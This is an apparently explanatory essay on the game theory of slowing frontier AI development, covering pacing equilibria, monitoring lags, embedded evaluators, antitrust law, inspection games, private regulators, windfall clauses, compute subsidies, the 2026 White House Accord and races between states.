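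By the end of November, Amodei (2026) had proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit recursive self-improvement, and tie the pace of development to progress in safety. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and put off training its next model by at least six weeks. On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold.

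Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", as quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. By early December, Congress had passed no such law. Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further, with a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

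### When pacing can hold without a law

Twelve days after Amodei's first essay, Fudenberg and Koh finished *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, which examines when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government involvement. Each firm can choose any speed from 0 to 1 at any moment, and its capability grows at that speed. In their other model, *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can't restart.

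Safety knowledge comes from outside the two firms and grows at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. It sets a threshold, and there is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below it. Above the threshold, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk grows the further that firm is above it. Racing means developing at speed 1, while pacing means staying on the threshold by developing at speed g.

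If a firm has capability X and its rival has capability Y, the firm's profit is

e^(aX − bY).

A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate a, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at rate b. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a is larger than b, so both firms earn more when both advance by the same amount.

Suppose that g is 0.5, a is 2, b is 1, and the firms discount future profits at a rate of 3 per period. Both start level on the threshold, with profits of 1 per period. If both pace, there is no risk of disaster and profits grow at a rate of g(a − b), which is 0.5, so all future profits are worth 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.40. If both race, profits grow at a rate of 1, but a disaster may end them. If the hazard, or the rate at which disasters arrive, is 0.9 per period, it reduces the value of future profits as a higher discount rate would, so racing is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9), or 0.345.

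If the hazard rises as the firms get further above the threshold, the theorem uses the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Stable strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(a − b) | Below 0.5 | Racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)a | Above 1 | Pacing |

The lower cutoff is the extra growth the firms get when both race instead of both pacing. If the hazard is below this cutoff, racing together is worth more to them than pacing together. A firm that races gets at least the value of a joint race whatever its rival does, because a slower rival would only increase its profit. When the hazard is this low, no promise or threat can make both firms pace forever.

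The upper cutoff depends on what a firm can achieve when its rival always races. If the two are level, slowing down alone makes nobody safer, since the rival's system becomes the more capable one. A firm with a small lead can postpone the danger by staying at the threshold until its rival catches up. But it gives up (1 − g)a in growth, which is 1 in the example, while the rival's progress hurts it as much as before, so waiting is worthwhile only if the hazard is above 1.

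Between the cutoffs, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh give the example of a firm that is on the threshold and 0.1 ahead of its rival, with an effective hazard of 0.9. If the leader paces, its rival catches up after 0.2 periods. If the leader expects the rival to keep racing after that, pacing is worth 0.340 to it and racing at once is worth 0.345, so it races. If it expects the rival to pace after catching up, pacing is worth about 0.37, so it paces.

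Slowing down together is much like a stag hunt, so public statements can be useful even if they bind nobody. In June 2026 Anthropic said that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) contrasts that statement with the 2023 open letter, after which no developer paused. Felstead thinks none could be confident that the others would follow.

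Firms may also wait too long to slow down. If they are already above the threshold, pacing requires them to stop until safety catches up, and in the meantime the danger continues and their profits don't grow. With a constant hazard of 0.9, two equally advanced firms would stop only if safety could catch up within about 0.12 periods. Otherwise they would keep racing, even though both would have paced if they had started at the threshold.

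### How late can a rival find out?

Between the cutoffs, both firms can keep pacing if each uses a grim trigger, a threat to race forever once the other stops pacing. Here the threat works whenever pacing is worth at least as much as racing.

A threat can deter only what the rival can see, and a developer may finish a system months before anyone outside learns of it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a monitoring lag, L, between when a firm develops a capability and when it deploys it, at which point its rival first finds out. A firm that secretly starts to race can build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds. It keeps that lead permanently because both firms then move at top speed.

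With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers as before, the value of cheating works out at

0.417 − 0.072e^(−2.4L).

If the rival notices at once, the lag L is zero and cheating is worth 0.345, less than the 0.40 from pacing. Cheating becomes more valuable as the lag grows, and it matches the value of pacing at a lag of 0.61 periods. By then the cheating developer has a lead of about 0.3, which makes its profits roughly 36 per cent higher than in a level race. The same calculation gives these limits for other hazards.

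| Hazard | Value of racing together | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | Pacing never lasts |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.09 periods |
| 0.75 | 0.364 | 0.27 periods |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.61 periods |
| 1 or more | 0.333 or less | No limit |

A period has no fixed length. If it were ten years, a hazard of 0.9 would mean about 9 per cent a year, and a rival would have about six years to notice. If growth, discounting and danger all ran five times as fast, the rival would have about 15 months. At a hazard of 0.6, the rival would have only about ten months in the first case and two months in the second. So the faster AI advances, the sooner developers need to find out what their rivals are doing.

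When the hazard is above 1, the lag does not matter because a firm would rather pace than take the risk of racing, even if it could race unseen. Racing can still persist at these hazards in this version of the model, which uses a weaker test of stability. Two firms that are level and both racing may continue however great the danger, since neither makes anyone safer by slowing down alone.

### Unreleased systems and inside evaluators

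The gap between the models developers have and the ones they release seems to be growing. Many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, according to the article that Ya Libnan reprinted. Anthropic also disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards, though the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary, reports that Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse. Withholding a dangerous system protects the public from misuse, but it also lengthens the monitoring lag because rivals can no longer judge a developer's progress by its products.

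Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment about the pace of development, and compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Fudenberg and Koh agree that an organisation such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, could shorten or remove the lag by tracking research inside a developer.

For that to work, the evaluators have to report a developer's progress to its rivals, because pacing depends on the rivals finding out. A bank supervisor reports to the regulator and keeps the bank's secrets from its competitors. An evaluator who did the same would help to catch unsafe practices but would not shorten the monitoring lag. The evaluator would have to reveal how fast a developer was moving without revealing its methods. A statement that the company had passed an agreed level of capability might be enough.

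Rivals would also have to believe the evaluator. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* alleges that METR has indirect financial ties to people close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Even an honest evaluator might do little to reassure OpenAI if Anthropic had chosen and paid it. Rivals would find it easier to trust evaluators whom the developers appoint jointly, or who work at several of them.

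The proposed waiting period would keep a new AI model out of research on its successors for 60 to 90 days, so a secret lead would grow more slowly and evaluators would have more time to find it. In the game-theoretic model, no firm can move faster than speed 1, so a cheating firm's lead stops growing once its rival responds. With recursive self-improvement, a better internal system could speed up work on the next one, and the lead might keep widening. The rival would then have to notice the cheating much sooner.

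Hidden systems can also be dangerous before anyone deploys them, which the model rules out. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that about 95 per cent of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on an internal research model. A developer that races in secret would therefore endanger itself sooner than the game-theoretic model implies, which should make cheating less attractive if the developer recognises the danger.

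### Third firms, safety research and unknown risks

A third firm makes pacing harder to sustain. If two developers pace and a third races, the first two gain little by holding back, and under the grim trigger they would all end up racing. Amodei similarly argues that one company abandoning voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

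He also thinks that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If a leader slows to half speed while its pursuer stays at full speed, it loses a six-month lead in one year and a twelve-month lead in two. American developers could therefore slow to half speed for perhaps a year or two without any agreement with China. This is about as much time as Amodei hopes to gain, but they could use up their lead only once, and the estimate holds only if all the American developers slow down.

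The assumption that safety knowledge rises at a fixed speed could be wrong, because slowing down might make it rise faster or slower. Developers that slow down can move people to safety work. According to InfoCom, Anthropic has already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and more than 100 others are due to join them. Such moves would raise g and make pacing easier to sustain. But if researchers need more capable systems before they can learn much, as Amodei believes was true in 2023, slower development would also slow down safety research.

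Both firms in the model know how large the hazard is and where the threshold lies. Real developers have to guess. If one developer estimates the hazard at 0.4, it would race, and a rival that estimates it at 0.9 would then race too, even though it would have preferred to pace. Developers may find it just as hard to agree on the threshold, because someone has to decide which tests a system must pass before they may build a better one. OpenAI's call for proof of safeguards at each threshold does not specify those tests.

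The model is too pessimistic in one respect. Its firms care about a disaster only because it would end their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms could sustain pacing more easily if they also counted some of the harm to everyone else.

Amodei also relies on a mechanism that the model leaves out, which he calls a "race to the top". He says that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He claims that those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so. In the payoff table, this raises the payoff for pacing alone, because a cautious developer gains staff and perhaps customers.

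The evidence that hiring spreads practices between companies is mostly Amodei's own account. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi worries that candidates may name a practice just because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He also objects that Anthropic tries to stay ahead in capability so that others will follow its example, which gives them a reason to race too. Amodei admits this tension. Hiring seems more likely to spread practices that are easy to adopt, such as publishing risk reports, than to persuade a company to give up its lead.

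### Is an agreement to slow down a cartel?

In Cournot's model, two owners of mineral springs could raise their profits at their customers' expense by agreeing to sell less water. Sellers that make such an agreement form a cartel. AI developers could gain in a similar way by agreeing to improve their systems more slowly. They would spend less on chips and research, and none would have to fear losing customers to a better system.

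Fudenberg and Koh exclude this motive by assuming that a is larger than b. Their firms lose money by slowing down together unless doing so prevents a disaster. If b were larger than a, each firm's progress would hurt its rival more than it helped itself, and the lower cutoff would be negative. The firms would then prefer joint pacing even if AI posed no danger. Nobody has measured a and b for AI companies, so we can't tell from the model whether their motive is safety or profit, and it could easily be both.

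Several critics think the motive is profit. The American Conservative argues that only established companies could afford to comply with the rules Amodei wants. Townhall's *Trump Smashes the 'Paced' Frontier AI Race* (2026) warns that a slowdown would freeze competition and protect OpenAI and Anthropic from everyone else. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, says large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of the proposed rules but firms with many small custom models cannot. Ya Libnan's article gives safety advocates' usual reply, that smaller models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download and change them.

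Whether a slowdown keeps developers in their current positions depends on which of them it slows. In the pacing equilibrium, the leader waits at the threshold while the follower races to catch up, so the leader gives up its advantage. An agreement that limited only the most capable systems would likewise reduce the leader's advantage and benefit newcomers.

Developers that agree to limit capability can also still compete on price. On 7 October, less than a month after Amodei's first essay, Anthropic released a small model that it said cost about 75 per cent less to run than its predecessor. One would not expect an ordinary cartel to compete on price in this way, although a customer who had paid for rapid improvement could still lose from a slowdown.

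Four subscribers to AI services have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the new name of Musk's AI company), claiming that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and so made subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The subscribers do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

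### What antitrust law allows

The Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification, usually including agreements to restrict output. Felstead thinks a court could see a joint pause as an agreement to restrict output.

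Safety may not be an adequate defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978, an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding among its members argued before the Supreme Court that price competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The court rejected the argument because, in its view, the law rests on the assumption that competition is good and leaves no room to argue that an industry is too dangerous for it. Felstead accepts that a court might be more lenient about AI, where a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in the bargain.

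The legal risk depends on how binding the agreement is. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should stop work on it, and other developers should stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the problem. According to Felstead, this raises little legal concern if each developer decides for itself whether to pause. A formal agreement among developers carries the greatest risk. Separate contracts with the same auditor are easier to defend, but one firm's failed test still halts another firm's work.

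Antitrust law discourages the features that make pacing last. Notice, verification and penalties for cheating help deter a secret race, but they also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. Even if the federal government approves the plan, lawyers have to consider triple damages, class actions and lawsuits by individual states.

The expected cost of lawsuits can change the game. In the basic stag hunt, joint pacing is worth 5 to each developer and racing alone is worth 3. If that cost reduced the payoff for joint pacing to 2.5, a developer would do better to race when its rival paced. The stag hunt would become a prisoner's dilemma, and trust would no longer be enough to sustain joint pacing.

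A slowdown that rests only on the threat of a future race may avoid much of this risk, because each firm can watch the other and decide for itself what to do, without a contract. But between the two cutoffs, both firms must come to expect pacing rather than racing. When one chief executive proposes a slowdown and others publicly endorse it, they may create that expectation, but a plaintiff may call the exchange an agreement. Evaluators raise a similar problem. A developer can admit them without coordinating with anyone, as Holland & Knight notes, but they make pacing more stable only if rivals learn what they find.

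Amodei proposes that the government mediate or waive antitrust rules. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. Felstead also opposes a general exemption but wants a narrow one, with conditions that stop developers from using it as cover for ordinary collusion. In an earlier article for Lawfare, he suggested modeling it on the existing exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have since opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and could use the inquiry to explain when they would judge a pause by the rule of reason. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a statute requiring developers to stop at specified levels of capability, because complying with it would not be a conspiracy.

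Joint safety research carries less legal risk than any agreement about speed. Holland & Knight advises that a court would view developers very differently if they invested together in safety while each set its own timetable. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives such projects partial protection. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, such research could also partly substitute for an agreement. If it raised g from 0.5 to 0.6, the cutoffs would fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.4 and 0.8. At a hazard of 0.9, always racing would no longer be a stable strategy, and a firm with a lead would have reason to slow down even if it expected its rival to keep racing.

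## Which rules change a developer's incentives, and which leave them as they were?

Even when a law requires safety work, a developer still has a reason to skip it, and can weigh what it would save against the penalty and the chance of getting caught. Game theorists study this choice with the inspection game, which they developed for arms control in the 1960s.

Suppose a developer gains 10 by cutting safety and pays a fine of 50 if an audit catches it. The inspector spends 2 on an audit and gains 20 from catching a violation. Neither sees the other's choice before choosing. The developer's payoff comes first in each cell.

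| | Inspector audits | Inspector stays away |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer complies** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |
| **Developer cuts safety** | −40, 18 | 10, 0 |

If the developer always complies, the inspector saves money by not auditing. The developer then does better by cutting safety, which makes audits worthwhile, and regular audits make the developer comply again. The only equilibrium is therefore mixed, with both choosing at random.

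If the inspector audits with probability a, cutting safety is worth 10 − 50a to the developer. The developer complies if a is above 20 per cent, and at exactly 20 per cent it does equally well either way. If the developer cuts safety with probability v, an audit is worth 20v − 2 to the inspector, which is zero when v is 10 per cent. In equilibrium, the inspector audits 20 per cent of the time and the developer cuts safety 10 per cent of the time.

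### Why a higher fine may not reduce violations

If the fine doubles to 100, the equilibrium audit rate falls from 20 to 10 per cent, but the developer still cuts safety 10 per cent of the time. The violation rate depends only on the inspector's payoffs (2 divided by 20), which don't include the fine. A higher fine would deter the developer if the inspector kept auditing as often as before. But with fewer violations to find, audits would no longer be worth their cost, so the inspector would cut back until violations returned to 10 per cent. Because there are fewer audits, the chance of an undetected violation rises from 8 to 9 per cent.

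Cheaper audits reduce violations. If new testing tools cut the cost of an audit from 2 to 1, the violation rate falls to 5 per cent. A higher fine also works if the inspector keeps the money, because catching a violation is then worth more to it. If an audit still costs 2, a fine of 50 would make a catch worth 70 and bring the violation rate to about 2.9 per cent, while a fine of 100 would make it worth 120 and bring the rate to about 1.7 per cent. However, the inspector would also have a reason to report violations that never happened.

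The result also fails if the inspector must audit at a fixed rate. Suppose a law sets the rate at 15 per cent. A fine of 50 then costs a violator 7.5 on average, less than the 10 it gains, so the developer always cuts safety. A fine of 100 costs the violator 15 on average, so the developer always complies.

A fixed audit rate is hard to maintain because audits that deter violations find nothing, and after a few clean years they look like a waste of money. But suppose the inspector's gain of 20 from catching a violation equals the harm the audit prevents. An inspector who is free to choose whether to audit then loses an average of 2 per round from harm and audit costs together. An inspector bound to audit 21 per cent of the time loses only about 0.4, because the developer never cuts safety.

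### Fines in Europe and audits in Illinois

The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the fine were always 3 per cent, a one-in-three chance of being caught would be enough to deter a developer that could gain 1 per cent of its turnover by skipping safety work. The fine would not deter a developer that could gain more than 3 per cent, however often the Commission investigated. A developer that expects a short lead to win it a very large prize could be in that position. But the Commission can also order a model off the market, which might cost the developer much more than the fine.

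The Act does not set how often the Commission must investigate, so the Commission is like the inspector that chooses how often to audit. Illinois plans audits of AI developers from 2028. When a law requires audits on a schedule, they take place whether or not anyone expects to find a violation.

There are few leading developers, so an inspector could audit them all. In the example, auditing five developers would cost 10 per round, and any fine above 10 would then deter them from cutting safety if every audit caught any violation. The quality of audits matters as much as their frequency. If auditors found only 40% of violations, a fine of 20 would cost a violator 8 on average, and developers would cut safety even though they knew an audit was coming.

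### Paying private regulators

Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, proposed that private regulators compete to find better ways of checking AI systems. Governments would oversee the regulators and set the results that developers had to achieve, and every developer would have to buy a regulator's services. Under self-regulation, by contrast, the industry sets its own goals.

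*Regulatory Markets* (2023) argues, in part, that governments lack the money to keep up with AI. In 2017 Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.5 billion on research and development, while the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion in total. The paper adds that private regulators would bring practical knowledge, whereas public debate tends to focus on a few politically prominent risks.

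A developer that can choose its regulator may choose a lenient one. Clark and Hadfield cite credit rating agencies as a warning. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid these agencies to rate the securities they were selling, and many high ratings proved wrong.

How the government pays private regulators could determine whether they work carefully. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) compares two ways of paying them. A "bounty" pays a regulator only for catching unsafe developers. "Vigilant" pay goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back from any that fail to catch an unsafe developer.

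The model builds on the evolutionary race between safe and unsafe developers. Careful regulation costs 1 more than careless regulation. A careful regulator catches an unsafe developer 60 per cent of the time, and a careless one never does. Developers see how careful their regulator is before they decide how safe to be. If the government pays 1.2, regulators get these payoffs.

| Developers' behaviour | Bounty, careful | Bounty, careless | Vigilant, careful | Vigilant, careless |
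|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

With a bounty of 1.2, careless regulators always do better than careful ones. A bounty of 2 would make careful regulation profitable as long as developers were unsafe, but developers that saw a careful regulator would start working safely, leaving the regulator with no violators to catch. In the inspection game, by contrast, a reward for catching violators keeps some audits going because the developer cannot predict them.

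Vigilant pay rewards a regulator for deterring unsafe work as well as for catching it. If developers are safe only when their regulator is careful, a careful regulator gets 0.2 and a careless one gets nothing. But if developers become safe regardless, a careless regulator keeps the full 1.2, so more regulators become careless again and unsafe work can return. Bova and colleagues therefore find that vigilant pay reduces unsafe work but doesn't eliminate it. Much higher pay would keep more regulators careful, but it would also slow developers down where the risk is low.

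The model assumes that the government discovers every unsafe developer that a regulator misses. If developers are safe only under a careful regulator, a payment of 1.2 works only if the government finds more than 83 per cent of the misses. With a payment of 2, it must find more than half. A government might learn of some misses from later accidents, but that would be too late if the accident were a catastrophe. Even with private regulators, the government therefore still needs to build its own ability to monitor developers, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge.

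### How a weak safety rule can backfire

Many companies adapt general-purpose models for particular uses, such as medical screening. Lawmakers might want to regulate only these companies, because the same model can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak rule applied only to them can make the finished product less safe.

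In the model, the developer first brings a system to a safety level g, at a cost of g². A specialist then raises that level to s, at a cost of (s − g)². Suppose customers pay for safety, so the finished product earns s, and the two companies split the revenue equally. Each receives half of what any extra safety earns, so each adds 0.25. The finished product has a safety level of 0.5, and each company's profit is about 0.19.

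Suppose a law requires the specialist, but not the developer, to reach a safety level of 0.49. The developer can then spend nothing on safety and leave it all to the specialist. The specialist still makes a tiny profit, since its revenue is 0.245 and its cost is 0.24. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

That is a small loss, but a minimum of 0.38 would reduce safety to 0.38. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety. With a minimum below 0.375, the developer earns more by continuing to invest in safety. A minimum above 0.5 raises safety, but most of the benefit may go to the developer. At 0.6, for instance, the specialist's profit is zero.

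The companies and their customers can all do better if the law binds both companies. If it requires the developer to reach 0.5 and the specialist to reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.25. The companies could not achieve this just by promising each other to do more, because once the developer had reached 0.5, the specialist could raise its own profit from 0.25 to about 0.31 by adding only 0.25 instead of the promised 0.5. The law makes both promises binding, which Laufer and colleagues suggest is one reason companies might ask for regulation.

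They prove that if the two companies share the revenue, there is always a weak minimum safety standard for specialists that backfires. The proof assumes that safety is the only quality that matters and that costs rise as in the example. Their simulations of products that also differ in performance show the same effect.

But the model has only one developer, so there is no race. It also assumes that specialists can add whatever safety the developer left out. If the danger is that the general-purpose AI can help someone build a weapon, a company that adapts it for hospitals may be unable to remove that ability. Leaving safety to specialists would then do more harm than the example suggests.

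### Sharing the winnings

Other proposals are meant to make winning the race less valuable. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which developers would promise to donate a large share of any extremely high profits from AI to good causes. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova and colleagues add this promise to the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams.

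Let t be the share of the winnings that developers pledge. Let w measure how much they dislike seeing the money donated, from 0 if a donation is as good as keeping the money to 1 if it is as bad as a disaster. The clause multiplies enmity by

(1 − t)/(1 − tw).

Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. Without a clause, the leader's safety is 0.4. If developers pledge half their winnings and w is 0.2, enmity falls to about 0.28 and the leader's safety rises to 0.72. If they pledge about 65 per cent, the leader takes full precautions.

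Although the leader gives away most of the prize under this pledge, its expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.87 because it no longer runs a 60 per cent risk of disaster. The second team's payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.70. As long as w was below about 0.71, the leader would gain from a clause strong enough to guarantee full safety. But a leader far enough ahead to take full precautions without the pledge would lose by joining.

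Developers might also sign before they know who is ahead, and they gain more from signing when the race is more dangerous. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 2, pledging everything benefits them if w is at most about 0.4. With five teams and an enmity of 1, that limit is about 0.93, so they would sign even if they thought a donation was nearly as bad as a disaster. Once developers know who is ahead, the leader may want a weaker clause, but Bova and colleagues find that the leader usually still prefers the original clause to no clause.

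One proposal is for a profit-sharing clause to take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no developer gives up profits while a rival keeps its own. However, this lets a single developer block the agreement by refusing to sign. The winning developer might also become powerful enough to ignore the courts, and then nobody could make it pay.

The formula also assumes that the winner can divide its prize like money. Developers racing for profit would have less to gain from winning, but those that want to decide how the world uses AI would still have a reason to win. The clause would lower their enmity only if it also required the winner to share that power.

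The value of the prize also matters in Gan's model of three racing labs. If it falls from half to a quarter of everything the industry stands to gain, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 per cent.

### Would dearer computing power make AI safer?

Governments can also change the cost of developing AI, for instance by taxing or subsidising computing power. More expensive computing power slows the development of more capable systems, but it also raises the cost of safety research. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask which effect is larger when developers split the computing power they buy between performance and safety.

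In their model, performance and safety depend on computing power as follows:

performance = B × (computing power for performance)^β

safety = A × (computing power for safety)^α / performance^θ.

Here safety is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a safety of 3 means a 75 per cent chance of avoiding one. The parameters α and β measure how quickly extra computing power improves safety and performance respectively, and θ measures how much harder a more capable system is to make safe. Each developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance.

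If the developers are identical, raising the price of computing power makes a disaster less likely only when θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1. If a developer uses four times as much computing power for both safety and performance, its performance doubles and its safety changes by a factor of 2^(1 − θ). When θ is 2, safety falls by half, so using more computing power increases the risk of disaster and a higher price reduces it. When θ is 0.5, safety rises by about 41 per cent, so a higher price increases the risk.

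The case for making computing power more expensive therefore depends on whether systems become harder to control faster than extra computing power improves safety research. Jensen and colleagues cite evidence that safety improves with computing power on some tests, but those tests used systems from 2022 or earlier, which were much less capable than those of 2026.

### Subsidising one developer

A government could instead subsidise one developer's computing power. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, a large enough subsidy brings the chance of disaster close to zero. The favoured developer gets so far ahead that its rivals can hardly compete, and can use its cheap computing power for safety. A smaller subsidy may do harm, because the developer can spend it on performance and its rivals may cut safety to keep up.

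Large subsidies work only because the value of the prize is fixed. A developer that also wanted a more capable system for its own sake, or wanted it sooner, might keep spending on performance even without a serious rival. The subsidy would also create a dominant developer, and with it a danger of concentrated power.

When greater performance makes safety much harder to achieve (when θ is high), a government that can afford only a moderate subsidy might do better to give it to the developer that is already better at improving performance. A bigger lead relieves that developer of some pressure to cut corners, while helping the laggard would make the race closer. If θ is high enough, however, giving no subsidy is safest. When θ is low, helping the laggard can be better, because both developers are willing to invest in safety and a wider gap would push the weaker one to invest less in it.

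Subsidising the more cautious developer is not always safer either. The subsidy helps if that developer thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does, and if only the winner can cause a disaster. If their views on this are closer, or if the loser can also cause a disaster, the subsidy may increase the risk of disaster. When the developers differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, it is often safer to help the less cautious one. With a lead, that developer has less reason to cut safety, and its cautious rival won't cut much to catch up.

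These findings come from computer calculations for many combinations of values, not from mathematical proofs. They are more useful as a warning against simple rules, such as always helping the safest company, than as a guide to which company to help. To use them as a guide, a government would have to estimate θ for systems that nobody has built yet.

### What the White House Accord leaves unchanged

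On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and to have an internal team make sure these controls work. Each also agreed to have an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The companies will meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, though its text says it may make sense to put these steps into law later.

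In the inspection game, a developer that faces no fine gains 10 by cutting safety, no matter how often an inspector visits. The accord's audits can therefore deter a company only if it would lose something else after a bad result, such as customers, staff or the support of its board. The accord does not require companies to publish the results, so customers and staff may never learn of them.

Gan argues that the accord does not slow the race, because it leaves each company free to choose its speed. A lab that delays by a month still loses ground to its rivals, even if it passes an audit. In his model, the three labs would still put half their computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would remain 75 per cent unless the audits improved safety.

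In Gan's model, labs respond to audits by racing faster rather than by doing more safety research. At baseline, they use 5 per cent of their computing power for safety.

| Computing power for safety | Racing labs' computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe in the race | Chance under a common rule on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 6% |
| 10% | 59% | 68% | 5% |
| 25% | 75% | 54% | 4% |

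The same thing happens if audits make safety research more productive. With a 25 per cent improvement, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent if the labs kept their old speed. But the labs would speed up, so the chance would fall only to 66 per cent.

Gan probably overstates how much faster the labs would go. In the model, labs that use 25 per cent of their computing power for safety and 75 per cent for capability research have none left for customers, which they accept only because customers bring in no revenue. Real developers need that revenue, so they might take the computing power for extra safety work from capability research instead. Even in Gan's model, raising the safety share to 25 per cent lowers the chance of catastrophe by 21 percentage points, which would be a large benefit from an agreement that does not limit speed.

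Auditors could also help developers slow down together by telling each company how fast its rivals were moving, but the accord does not require them to. Even if Congress made all four layers of control compulsory, a developer that passed every audit could still build its next model as fast as it liked.

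## Can rival states restrain each other?

Congress could turn the White House Accord into law and fine any American developer that broke it. No legislature or court has that power over both the United States and China, so the two states would have to enforce an agreement themselves. If one broke it, the other could resume racing or use force, such as by hacking, sabotaging or bombing its rival's data centres. Each side must also guess what the other would do with a lead.

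### When the country behind takes the bigger risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to deploy a dangerous technology, such as an AI weapon. Each state can deploy now or wait until it understands the technology better.

Each state has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3, and both states can see both levels. In every period, each state has some chance of moving up a level. It can deploy the most powerful AI system it knows how to build, or a weaker one that it understands better. A deployment may win the race, cause a disaster that harms both states, or fail harmlessly, in which case the race goes on. A state that reaches level 3 wins without danger. Winning is worth 0, a disaster −1 and losing −e, where e is the enmity between the states.

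Suppose each state has a 20 per cent chance of moving up a level in each period, and deployments have these results.

| Version deployed | Wins | Causes a disaster | Fails harmlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest version, at level 2 | 36% | 30% | 34% |
| Older version, at level 2 | 35% | 5% | 60% |
| Only version, at level 1 | 10% | 30% | 60% |

If both states deploy, the more powerful version takes effect first. If the versions are equally powerful, the order is random. The model's safest equilibrium gives the probability that the race eventually ends in disaster.

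| Enmity | One state at level 2, the other at level 1 | Both at level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 37% | 10% |

When enmity is 0.3, neither state deploys while one is behind. The laggard would rather lose than risk a disaster, so the leader can wait. If the laggard catches up, both deploy the older version because either might now win first, which makes a close race more dangerous than one with a clear leader.

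When enmity (e) is 0.9, the laggard deploys at once, even though its version is three times as likely to cause a disaster as to win. If it waits, it will probably lose, which it considers almost as bad as a disaster. A laggard that was certain to lose by waiting would gamble once if −0.3 − 0.6e were greater than −e, which is true when e is above 0.75. If the laggard caught up, it could deploy an equally powerful version with only a 5 per cent risk of disaster, so catching up makes the race safer in this case.

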